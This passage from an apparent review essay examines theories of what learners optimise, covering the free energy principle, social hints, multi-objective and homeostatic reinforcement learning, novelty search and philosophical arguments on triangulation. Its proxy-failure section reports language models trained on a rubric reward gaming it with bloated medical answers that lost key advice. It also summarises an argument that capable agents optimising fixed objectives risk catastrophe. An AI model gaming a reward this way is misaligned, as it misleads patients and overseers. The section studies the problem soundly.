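Defenders reply that surprise depends on the organism's own model. If an animal's model gives starvation a probability of 1 in 1,000, starving would be very surprising, at 6.9 nats. A dark room may be predictable at first, but it becomes more surprising as the animal gets hungrier. This answers the objection as stated, but the expectation of food now plays the role that a reward for food played in the previous theory. The theory would fit a bat that seeks out a dark cave just as well, by assuming different expectations.

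Defenders can also appeal to the credit for information. Once an agent has learned that a room is dark and silent, it can learn nothing more by staying there. The agent also would not watch random static forever, because static is unpredictable but uninformative. This reply is plausible for curious animals, but it depends on using expected free energy to guide action, because the surprise of a single observation includes no credit for what an agent could learn.

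Animals do spend part of each day in something like a dark room, when they sleep. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that neural activity continues during sleep, that experience continues in dreams, and that Hobson and Friston have a free-energy account of dreaming. It concludes from this that low sensory input does not by itself refute the theory.

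### Whether the free energy principle could be false

The principle can accommodate bats, squirrels and sleepers, which raises the suspicion that no behaviour could count against it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* identifies this generality as the main target of critics. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* gives the core idea that if a system keeps its structure over time, we can model it as if it minimised free energy. The paper applies this framework to product design.

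The theory also faces technical objections. It separates a system from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*, a boundary of sensing and acting states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. *System-level nonequivalence* reports challenges to the assumptions about these blankets and to the step from random physical dynamics to inference, and considers both disputes unresolved.

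Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle. In a 2018 interview he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, a general principle of mechanics, and said that evidence can support or undermine only hypotheses about how a system realises the principle, such as predictive coding. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) likewise says that active inference leads to specific models that researchers can build and test, but is not itself a model.

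This is a good defence of the mathematics, but a model's success is then evidence only for that model, because its failure would not have counted against the principle. The comparison with physics is also less favourable than it looks. A physicist applying Fermat's principle to a pond can measure the speed of light in water separately and then predict the angle of the ray. But a theorist who infers an animal's expectations from its behaviour and then uses them to explain the same behaviour has predicted nothing. The theory needs an independent way to establish what the animal expects, for example from its physiology or history.

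The principle is therefore best read as a claim that systems behave as if they were optimising. *System-level nonequivalence* makes the related point that a system's surprise can equal its minimised free energy even if the system performs no Bayesian inference. Predictive coding makes the stronger claim that the brain contains particular signals that represent predictions and errors. Cross-entropy, like the fitted line's squared error, is a training objective.

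### How other people could help a learner that is stuck

Even if a brain reduces prediction error, it may not find the best model. Bengio assumes that brains learn through small changes that reduce error, because synapses change slowly. He expects such a learner to reach an *effective local minimum*, where its learning procedure stops making visible progress, whether or not small changes could still reduce the error.

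Bengio based this on experience with artificial networks. Adding layers often made results worse when researchers trained all the layers together, and in one set of experiments no two training runs ended at the same solution. He thinks the brain represents abstract concepts through many successive stages of processing, so he infers that a person is unlikely to discover such concepts alone.

People can help each other learn by naming things they both see. Their brains cannot exchange connections directly, because the strength of each connection only makes sense in the context of the others. But a child who hears "dog" near both a poodle and a greyhound gets evidence that these animals have something in common. The child needs no extra objective to learn from this, since trying to predict what they sense includes trying to predict the speech they hear.

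Suppose a learner has one parameter, w, and its error is 2 at w = 1, rises to 3 at w = 2, then falls to 0 at w = 4. A learner at w = 1 that takes only small steps that reduce its error is stuck. Now suppose that failing to predict a good teacher's words adds an error of 2 × (4 − w). The totals at the three points are then 8, 7 and 0, so the learner can reach w = 4 by small steps that each reduce the total. If the teacher were stuck at w = 1, the added error would instead be 2 × (w − 1), and the totals would be 2, 5 and 6. Even a learner already at w = 4 would then move back to w = 1.

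Bengio himself says that communication changes the learner's training criterion, so that bad minima may stop being minima. A defender of the single-objective model can reply that the objective was always to predict everything, including speech, though what that objective requires in practice depends on whom the learner talks to. Bengio also allows for exchanges without a designated teacher, in which each person trusts the other to some degree and has to reconcile what they hear with what they know. Even then, each brain does its own learning, whereas the account called polyphonic inference locates understanding in the interaction.

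Bengio thinks new ideas come largely from combining old ones. If many people each search on their own, the search speeds up at best in proportion to their number. But if a solution has three parts with 100 options each, a group that could judge each part separately would need to try only 300 options instead of a million combinations. Bengio concedes that ideas are rarely so independent, because the value of one depends on the others.

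### Experiments with hints

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) tested whether hints help a network learn. Each image contained three simple shapes, which could differ in rotation and size, and the network had to decide whether all three were the same type. With hints, the first part of the network learned to identify the shape in each of the image's 64 patches, and the second part used these identifications to answer the question. A network with the same structure but no hints was trained only on the final yes-or-no answer. Guessing would give an error of about 50%.

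| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Most of the other methods tested, including decision trees and standard image-recognition networks, stayed near 50% even with 80,000 images. The hints clearly helped, but they also gave the network 64 labels per image instead of one.

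It is less clear that the network without hints was stuck. It made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes, so it had met its training objective but failed to generalise. Gülçehre and Bengio therefore also trained networks on a stream of new images, which rules out memorising a fixed set. One version still had an error of 50.1% after 1.58 million images, while another reached 27.5% after about 1.05 million. This is better evidence of difficulty in optimisation, but they acknowledge that it was unclear why such stalls happened, and that recent work suggested true local minima were generally not the cause.

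Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then removed much of the difficulty without hints. Using the same 80,000-image training set, they reached an error of 1% with newer training techniques and a generic network that had 98.5% fewer parameters. The difficulty was therefore partly due to the methods of the time. Bengio's word "effective" allows for this, but the result makes the original experiment weak evidence for a lasting limit on solitary learners. Ramapuram and Webb also devised a harder task, matching up pairs of symbols, on which none of their conventional networks exceeded 92% accuracy after 100 million examples. They used their insight into the problem to design the network that solved it, which is arguably another way for people to give a learner a hint.

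More recent theory also suggests that a network can learn an abstract relation without help from another learner. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied a small network that judged whether two inputs were the same. When training substantially changed its internal representations, the network learned from relatively few symbols and could compare symbols it had never encountered. It needed far more symbols when its representations stayed almost fixed. The difference came from how the researchers set up the training.

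### Experiments with populations

Bengio suggested testing his larger claim by simulating learners that share their discoveries and comparing them with isolated ones. In one such simulation, *Meme and Variations* (2013), imitation made a population improve faster and reach a higher average fitness. A mix of imitation and invention gave the best results.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained reinforcement learning agents on tasks such as working out a sequence of digits or finding a short route between cities. Each new generation could watch the previous one and explore for itself. These agents outperformed agents that learned over a single lifetime with the same total experience, even though each agent maximised only its own reward. In one of the two versions, however, the researchers picked the best member of each generation for the next to watch,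 so the agents did not have to work out whom to learn from.

Choosing the right teacher matters even more in Cox and Adams's *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026). Each agent is a single artificial neuron that receives two mixtures of two hidden signals and learns to track one of the signals. When 100 agents learned alone, 70 found the signal that was easier to detect and 30 found the harder one, which the researchers suppose might be more useful. When agents also learned from randomly chosen neighbours, the whole population converged on the easier signal. But when Cox and Adams gave enough extra influence to teachers closer to tracking the harder signal, a single agent that had found it led the other 99 to it.

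But Cox and Adams calculated this influence from each teacher's distance to the solution they had designated as better, and real learners do not know in advance which solution is better. The model shows that a group can escape a poor solution if it can recognise a better one, but not how it would recognise one. Bengio suggests methods such as scientific replication and blind review, which let people judge an idea separately from the person who proposed it. These may not be enough, since *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that science as a whole can settle into a local minimum. To improve the search, Bengio also recommends varied education, competing schools of thought and more research on risky ideas.

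## Several objectives, or none fixed in advance

In theories of reward and of prediction error, a learner has one quantity to improve. But an animal needs food, water, warmth and company, and can lack one while having plenty of another. A theorist can propose a formula that combines these needs into one total, but some researchers think a learner that receives only the total loses information it needs. Others think no formula can be written in advance, because learners acquire new aims as they go.

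### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to the reward-is-enough hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept that an agent could learn to imitate others by maximising a scalar reward, but think abilities such as social intelligence involve trade-offs between aims that the agent should keep separate. Their alternative, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, gives the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

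Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. An orchard offers 10 units of food and no water, a spring offers 10 units of water and no food, and a meadow offers 4 units of each. Let food have a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and water a weight of 1 − w.

| Place | Food | Water | Weighted sum | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
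| Meadow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so the orchard or the spring scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects the meadow. But an animal that has to eat and drink every day should go to the meadow. Ranking each place by the smaller of its two values selects it.

Weighted sums can select some compromises. If the meadow offered 6 units of each, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. But no weighted sum selects a compromise when some mixture of the extremes would give more of everything on average. Vamplew and colleagues express this in terms of the *Pareto front*, the set of options where doing better on one aim means doing worse on another. The meadow is on a part of the front that curves inwards, so no weighted sum selects it.

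### Whether the smaller value is also a single number

A defender of scalar reward can point out that the smaller value is also a scalar, so a designer could calculate it and give it to the agent as an ordinary reward. In an Alignment Forum essay, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton saying, after a talk they gave in 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

They reply that their agent does turn the vector into a scalar, but internally, after it has received the separate rewards. This affects what the agent can learn. An agent that receives only the smaller value gets 0 at both the orchard and the spring, so it cannot tell them apart. If heavy rain then leaves water everywhere, this agent has to explore again to find food, while an agent that recorded both numbers can go straight to the orchard. Vamplew and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving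 car that has learned to balance speed, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes expensive, a car trained on one combined reward has to relearn how to drive economically, while a car that learned about each aim separately can change the weights and switch policy at once.

The combined reward may also arrive too late to help much. If an animal eats in the morning and drinks in the afternoon, nobody can calculate the smaller of the day's two totals until evening, so the agent would receive zeros all day and then a single number. Vamplew and colleagues admit that slow learning doesn't contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is not about speed. But they add that the best action at noon depends on how much the agent has already eaten and drunk, so it has to keep track of both quantities anyway.

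Suppose the animal tosses a coin each morning to choose between the orchard and the spring. The smaller of its food and water values is 0 every day, so the average of the smaller value is 0, which is worse than the meadow's 4. But the animal averages 5 units each of food and water a day, and the smaller of those averages is 5, which is better than the meadow's 4. The first calculation suits an animal that must eat and drink daily, and the second suits one that can store food and water. An agent that receives only the smaller value each day can maximise only that value's average, whereas an agent that receives both values can maximise either quantity.

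These are good reasons to give a learner separate rewards, though this usually requires more computation and the methods are less mature. They are weaker reasons to deny that its choices maximise a scalar, since it still ranks its options by one number when it acts. Vamplew and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some priorities, such as never giving up any safety for more speed, have no scalar equivalent. Whether this claim holds depends on the conditions Bowling and colleagues set out for the reward hypothesis.

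### Needs that compete for one body

Vamplew and colleagues think animals pursue several objectives, such as food, water, sex and company, without necessarily representing reproduction as a goal. Even one nutrient can involve several signals. The body monitors salt through taste, sensations after swallowing, and detectors of the blood's concentration.

Many of these needs involve *homeostasis*, the process of keeping an internal quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, near a set point. A *homeostatic drive* measures how far the body is from its set points. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a scalar theory in which any fall in the total drive counts as reward. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) notes their proof that maximising this discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted drive.

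One version of the formula raises each shortfall to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. If an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, its drive is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. Drinking one unit reduces the drive to about 4.12, a reward of 4.93. Eating one unit reduces it only to 9, a reward of 0.06. A single reward can therefore direct an animal to its most urgent need, and the value of food can change with hunger even though the formula stays the same.

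*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with an agent made of separate modules. Both agents lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. Each agent observed its four internal levels and the resources in the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Staying beside one resource would satisfy one need while the other three levels kept falling. Each agent had a single lifetime of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

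The single-reward agent used one neural network and the combined drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with about the same number of parameters in total, and each network received a reward for only one need. Each network scored the four possible moves, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total score. The researchers tuned settings such as the discount factor to suit the single-reward agent, then used the same settings for both.

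A learner of this kind normally has to make some random moves, or it may never discover anything better than its first success. The single-reward agent improved as the researchers lengthened its initial period of random exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent, with almost no such period, did at least as well as the best single-reward agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module caused the others to explore. When thirst was strongest, for example, the agent headed for the water, and the module for food learned about places it would not have led the agent to.

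The researchers also fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through each lifetime, a value neither agent had encountered. Across 50 runs, this disrupted the single-reward agent's control of its other three levels, with no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them stable. The same team's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a wider range of environments and finds that modular agents still coped well as the number of needs grew.

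This is evidence that separate objectives can help an agent learn. But the 2022 environment was very simple, with resources that never ran out and needs that never affected each other. Real needs interact, as when salty food makes an animal thirsty. The two agents also differed in more than the number of objectives. With only one need, the drive formula gives the square of the shortfall, so the four modules together worked to lower the sum of the squared shortfalls, which was not quite the other agent's objective. The modular agent also still combined its modules' scores into a single total for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

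### What dopamine signals show

If the brain had one reward, we might expect one signal to carry it. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells release when events turn out better than expected. This release matches the *reward prediction error* in many learning algorithms, which is the reward an agent gets plus the future reward it now expects, minus the reward it had predicted.

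The dopamine signal seems more varied than that. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite recent work in which individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of a situation, and other work finding several independent pathways that carry rewards from inside the body to the dopamine system. Vamplew and colleagues add that dopamine appears to guide learning in brain areas that process sight, sound, smell and taste. They accept that one region at the front of the brain may represent the value of different goods on a common scale, but note that the goods' relative values change as an animal gets hungry or thirsty.

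This evidence counts against the idea that every dopamine neuron signals the same error. It doesn't show how many objectives there are, because a system with one objective can also have many error signals. If an animal expected 3 units of reward from a fruit's sweetness and 2 from its water, and got 4 and 1, the errors are +1 and −1. Two neurons could signal these errors separately even if the animal's only goal were to maximise the total. A changing exchange rate doesn't require several objectives either, since Keramati and Gutkin's single formula produces such a rate.

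### Proxy failure

A single objective can also go wrong because it only approximates what someone wanted. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes *proxy failure* as a problem that arises when an agent optimises a proxy, which is an approximation of the target. At first, the easiest ways to raise the proxy may also serve the target. Once the agent has exhausted those, it finds ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the target or harm it. For example, the human taste for sweet food now leads many people to overeat.

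*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both the proxy and something closer to the target. The researchers trained small language models to answer medical questions. These questions have no simple answer key, so another language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria the answer met. The researchers called the score on criteria of this kind *coverage*. They also measured *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an urgent referral clearly.

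In the smaller of two models, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. One trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Before training began, the researchers measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the reward. Mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore miss the most important decision and regain the lost points by adding unrequested reminders. The researchers then changed how they combined the criteria and trained new models.

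| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which must be met in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged together as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria rewritten into groups, with conditions that void a group | 36.8 | 35.0 |

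Limiting length barely helped, but combining the same criteria differently recovered a third or more of the loss. Within each group, the reward works rather like the smaller-value rule in the food and water example, because meeting one criterion can't make up for missing another. But the reward still adds up the groups' scores, so success in one group can offset failure in another. None of the new rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. Weighted sums didn't do harm everywhere, though, since the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks. Language models rather than doctors judged all the answers, but judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they were shown no criteria.

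A defender of single objectives can say that the problem in the experiment was the choice of objective, not the use of a single one. The evidence largely supports this. The training that failed most badly already used many criteria, so having many aims did not prevent the failure, and every improved version still gave the model a single number.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues nevertheless see diversity as the main defence against proxy failure. They cite separate circuits in the hypothalamus for feeding, drinking and mating, and compare the striatum, another part of the brain, to a "parliament" that arbitrates between goals. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but they think the goals track it better when balanced than when an animal pursues one to excess, as in addiction. This is plausible, but in light of the medical experiment, the balance may matter more than the number of goals.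 An animal with separate drives for food and water could still die of thirst if eating more offset its drive to drink.

The reply also assumes that someone could find the right objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this may be impossible in practice when an objective judges only outcomes and the agent is very capable. In their model, a designer can communicate only a limited amount of information about what they want, so the agent optimises a proxy. A weak agent does little harm with it. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Marklund et al. prove that under certain conditions almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies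 an impractically large amount of information. The argument would still apply if several aims were combined into a better formula, because the result would still be a fixed objective about outcomes.

### Searching for novelty

*Novelty search*, an algorithm by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, searches without measuring progress towards a goal. It starts with a population of random programs, for example ones that steer a robot. It runs each program and records some feature of its behaviour, such as where the robot stops. It then scores each behaviour by its average distance from the most similar ones in an archive of earlier behaviours. It makes small random changes to the high-scoring programs to produce the next population, then repeats the cycle.

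Suppose earlier robots stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, and two new robots stop at 2.5 and 6 metres. If novelty is the average distance from the two nearest earlier stops, the first robot scores (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 and the second scores (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. The algorithm favours the second robot, whichever of the two is closer to the exit.

Novelty search can help in a maze where the exit lies just behind a wall and the only route to it first leads away. A search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck beside the wall, because every route out of the dead end first makes the score worse. Novelty search soon runs out of new places in the dead end, so it favours robots that go elsewhere. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with simulated robots, novelty search solved a maze with deceptive dead ends far more often than a search for closeness did.

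The result shows that pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way to reach it, but straight-line distance was a misleading objective for such a maze. Rewarding the robots for reducing their distance to the exit along the corridors would have led them out, although the researchers would have had to solve the maze first to calculate that distance. Novelty search also depends on choosing the right feature to record. Recording where each robot stops spreads the search through the maze, whereas recording how its wheels wobble might keep producing new wobbles while the robots stay in the dead end.

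It is more accurate to say that novelty search has no fixed goal in the maze than that it has no objective. The algorithm scores each behaviour for novelty and favours the highest score, so every round is an optimisation. But the scores depend on what the search has already found. Stopping at 6 metres is very novel the first time and soon becomes ordinary, so the algorithm never has a fixed ranking of places to stop. The scoring rule becomes fixed if we include the whole archive in the description of each outcome. It then gives every combination of archive and behaviour one number, which meets the definition of an objective.

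### Learning as adaptation

In the standard picture of reinforcement learning, an agent looks for the best policy and has finished learning when it finds one. In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", Abel and colleagues propose treating learning as adaptation instead. For example, a squirrel always has more to learn as its forest gains new predators and loses old trees.

That alone doesn't remove the objective. If the data behind the fitted line drifted so that the best slope moved from 2 to 3, gradient descent would follow it by reducing the same squared error. Learning would never finish, even though the objective stayed the same. So the case against a fixed objective has to rest on something more specific about adaptation, which, as Hamidi and Deacon observe, Abel and colleagues don't define concretely.

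Hamidi and Deacon take their definition from evolution. They argue that adaptation combines two processes, one that improves how well organisms fit a particular way of life and another that produces new ways of life. Organisms escape competition by moving into unused niches, and they change their surroundings, which creates new problems and opportunities for others. Often they only need to survive long enough to reproduce, not to do as well as possible. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisfice" for meeting a minimum standard in this way. On this view, there is no overall scale on which grass is better or worse than a grasshopper.

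This could describe learning within one lifetime if something like evolution happens inside the learner, as it does in the immune system. The immune system produces many varied receptors partly at random, and contact with an infection selects the ones that recognise it, so the body can learn to respond to substances that neither it nor its ancestors had met. Some neuroscientists propose that patterns of brain activity also copy themselves, vary and compete, though Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that earlier versions of this idea won few supporters.

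The account usefully corrects the assumption that evolution only climbs towards higher fitness, but it is less convincing when applied to individual learners. Even if grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked against each other, a single grasshopper may still be able to rank its own aims. Selection inside a brain also needs a criterion for which patterns survive. In the model that Hamidi and Deacon describe as the most concrete, patterns of activity spread according to the "fitness" of the solutions they produce, so each solution needs a score. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that solutions need only meet a minimum standard, and they have a separate, formal argument that drives with hard limits don't reduce to a scalar reward.

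### Learners that choose their own goals

People also take up goals that neither their bodies nor anyone else gave them. In 2009, for example, Terry Burrows set a world record by cleaning three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) takes this example from the *Guinness Book of World Records* and suggests that creating objectives may be an important part of human intelligence. In its two-level model, an agent chooses a goal at the higher level and learns to reach it at the lower level in the usual way, with a reward of 1 for success.

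The higher level needs some way to compare goals. If it simply preferred goals with high expected reward, the agent would choose something easy and repeat it forever. Gershman proposes *expected prediction error*, which is high when pursuing a goal is likely to go better than the agent currently estimates:

U = V − V̂

V is the expected discounted reward from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. Gershman calls U a *subjective function* because it depends on the agent's internal state as well as the world. The figures below are for a child choosing what to do next.

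| Goal | Expected reward, V | Child's estimate, V̂ | Expected prediction error, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie a shoelace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ride a bicycle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fly by flapping arms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The child chooses the bicycle. As the child's estimate rises to match the results, U falls to zero and another goal becomes more attractive. Self-deception doesn't help much, because if the agent decided to find everything wonderful, its estimates would soon rise to match and the expected error would again be zero.

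Gershman cites experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz as evidence that people choose their own goals and pursue them sensibly. When asked to fetch a pencil from a wall, most four- and five-year-olds took one within easy reach, but when invited to play a game to get the pencil, children tended to choose one they had to jump for. In another task, children told to fetch some stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed a spiral path on the floor. These results show that children can change what they are trying to do. They are less specific evidence for expected prediction error, since the children may simply have enjoyed jumping.

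The theory also predicts that people who expect too much will avoid information, because the surprise would be unpleasant. Gershman notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic tests. Pigeons can show the opposite pattern. In one experiment they preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, but only if a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the reward, so the light brought good news on average. His independent reason for expecting this is that a delay before the food makes its value harder to judge. Without such a reason, a theorist could explain avoiding information by assuming optimism and seeking it by assuming pessimism, much as a free-energy theorist can choose an animal's expectations to fit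 what it does.

It is also unclear how an agent could use the formula. To know that cycling will go better than estimated, the child seems to need a second, more accurate estimate, but could then use it to correct the first. Gershman assumes that the first estimate stays frozen or changes slowly, which gives the second time to be useful. He acknowledges that the proposal is not yet a complete algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals.

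Gershman describes a subjective function as a higher-order objective function, so he does not claim to have eliminated objectives. He concedes that any two-level model of this kind can be rewritten as a single-level one if the description of each state includes the agent's condition. He argues for two levels because an agent has a much smaller problem to solve once it has settled on a goal, and because people seem to commit to goals, sometimes stubbornly.

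Gershman's agent therefore has a fixed objective, if we define an objective as a rule that gives every state of a learner one number. But we can predict much less about where learning will lead from this objective than from squared error. When we minimise squared error with a suitable learning rate, the fitted line ends at w = 2 wherever it starts. If two children in the same house follow Gershman's formula, one could become a cyclist and the other a pianist, because each goal they choose changes what they can do and what they expect, and so which goal they choose next.

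## Understanding as the product of interaction between perspectives

The main rival to single-objective models holds that learners depend deeply on other perspectives, whereas Gershman's child could take up cycling without anyone else's help. Supporters of this view make claims of very different strength. The *constitutive claim* is that there is no understanding without another perspective, so a creature that had always been alone would have no thoughts. The *functional claim* is that people can reason alone, but that reasoning works best in exchange with others and may have evolved for it. The *architectural claim* is that a single mind already consists of many perspectives.

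A lifelong hermit who thought clearly would refute the constitutive claim. The functional claim would be in doubt only if hermits reasoned as well as people who argue with each other, and even then the architectural claim could be true.

### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known case for the constitutive claim in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), a collection of his essays. He argues that thought depends on *triangulation*, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions. Part of the argument concerns what a thought is about. Suppose a child says "table" whenever a table is in view.

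1. In the simplest cases, a thought is about whatever typically causes it.
2. The child's word has a whole chain of causes, including the table, the light it reflects and the activity of nerves in the eye.
3. Nothing in the child's own responses picks out one link in this chain. The nerves even have a better claim than the table, because they would produce the word if something else stimulated them in the same way.
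4. An adult who also responds to tables, and who notices that the child's responses resemble each other, shares one of these causes with the child. A line from the child to the world and a line from the adult to the world cross at the table.
5. So without a second creature, there is no answer to the question of what the child is talking about.

Davidson thinks there would be no fact to discover, rather than one we couldn't discover, because a lone creature's world "can be any size".

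The other part of the argument concerns error. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. To believe something, a creature must have the concept of belief, and so must grasp that beliefs can be wrong.
2. A creature can have this concept only if its experience gives it occasion to apply the concept.
3. Only communication provides such occasions, by revealing another view of the same world that may conflict with the creature's own.
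4. So a creature has beliefs only if it shares a language with another and has communicated with it.

These conditions are demanding. Davidson denies that dogs have beliefs. He grants that some monkeys triangulate in a simple way, since they give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond appropriately. But he does not count this as thought or language.

He doesn't require the two parties to agree, or even to speak alike. He thinks the only two speakers in the world could understand each other even if one spoke Sherpa and the other English. The other person matters because they have a separate view of the same object, not because they set a standard the speaker has to copy.

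### The solitary thinker

Montminy's *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (2003) tests the argument on a Robinson Crusoe who has spent his whole life alone. A stick half under water looks bent to him, and later looks straight from another angle. He throws a stone into a pond, expecting it to sink, and it bounces off ice. A distant horse seems to have three legs, and he imagines how it might look from somewhere else. In each case Robinson can discover that things may not be as they seem. In a similar example from Ludwig, what looks like a man on a hillside turns out, from closer up, to be a withered tree. If one person can supply the conflicting views at two different times, communication isn't the only source of the idea of error.

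A defender of Davidson can reply that Robinson has corrected a mistake only if both impressions were about the stick. If they were about two patterns of light, one bent and one straight, neither was wrong. On this reply, the two parts of the argument are linked, because a creature's thoughts must be about something definite before they can be mistaken. Verheggen (2018) complains in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that commentators have deeply misunderstood what Davidson wrote about triangulation.

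But Montminy also answers the part about causes. Suppose Robinson looks at a banana and says "banana" shortly before he first meets another person, Friday, and does the same thing some time afterwards. Montminy sees no reason to think the meeting alone changed what the word is about. It seems enough that someone like Friday could have identified the banana as a shared cause. On this weaker view, a thinker must be able to triangulate but need never have done so.

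Montminy also doubts that triangulation settles what anyone's words refer to. We could take "banana" to mean "stimulation coming from a banana" and "ripe" to mean "stimulation coming from a ripe thing", and adjust every other word to match. Robinson's and Friday's sentences would then be true in the same circumstances as before. We could reinterpret their talk of the "common cause" of their reactions in the same way. Montminy concludes that people can have thoughts despite this ambiguity, in which case it is no reason to deny thoughts to Robinson.

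These objections count mainly against the claim that a thinker must actually have communicated with someone. They leave open the weaker claim that a thinker must be the kind of creature that could compare views with another. Davidson said his reasons for linking thought to language were nothing like a proof.

It is hard to say what observation would refute Davidson. An animal raised in complete isolation that checked a doubtful perception before acting on it would be a promising counterexample, but Davidson could deny that checking requires beliefs, as he does with dogs. Montminy mentions a lower standard, on which a creature has beliefs if it is disposed to adjust its representations appropriately when it gets new evidence. Many solitary animals probably meet that standard, so the dispute is largely about which standard to use.

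The argument does show that theories of prediction error leave open whether a learner's model describes tables or patterns of light. Such theories score the learner on the signals that reach its senses, and the score is the same either way. But this open question is about what the model means, and it doesn't show that learning has no single objective. A child who triangulates with an adult could still learn the word "table" by reducing one error, as Bengio supposes.

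### Thinking as internalised conversation

Other writers give conversation a role in how thinking develops. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose students published his lectures as *Mind, Self, and Society* in 1934, began with the example of a dogfight. One dog bares its teeth, the other backs away, and the first adjusts to that. Each dog responds to the other's gestures without needing to know what they mean. For Mead, a gesture becomes a meaningful symbol when it prompts the same response in the person who makes it as in others. Someone who shouts "Fire!" is also ready to run. Speech is well suited to this because we hear our own words much as others do.

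Mead thought reflective thinking was an exchange that people can carry on alone once they can call up others' responses in themselves. He added that children learn to take the viewpoint of a whole group, as a baseball player has to anticipate what everyone else on the field will do.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose *Thought and Language* appeared in 1934, held that a child's higher mental abilities appear first between people and then within the child. For example, a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and its mother takes the movement as a request and fetches the toy. The baby later makes the movement to signal to her, and reaching becomes pointing. Vygotsky gave a similar account of young children's talking aloud to themselves as they work. He believed that this talk became silent and abbreviated as children grew up, and turned into inner speech, whereas Jean Piaget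 had thought that it simply faded.

On these accounts, a person thinking alone still uses more than one perspective, for example by proposing a plan and then raising the objection a friend would make. This is compatible with Robinson's objection to Davidson if thinking could also develop in some other way. Finding children who had almost no conversation but reasoned as their peers do would be evidence against Mead and Vygotsky. Adults who report no inner speech would be weaker evidence, since an internal exchange needn't use words.

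### Participatory sense-making

Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo think that Mead and Vygotsky leave something out by emphasising what ends up inside the individual. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), they argue that an interaction can develop a pattern of its own, which then affects what the participants do and how they make sense of things. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step to the same side, then both to the other, so that their attempts to get past each other prolong the encounter.

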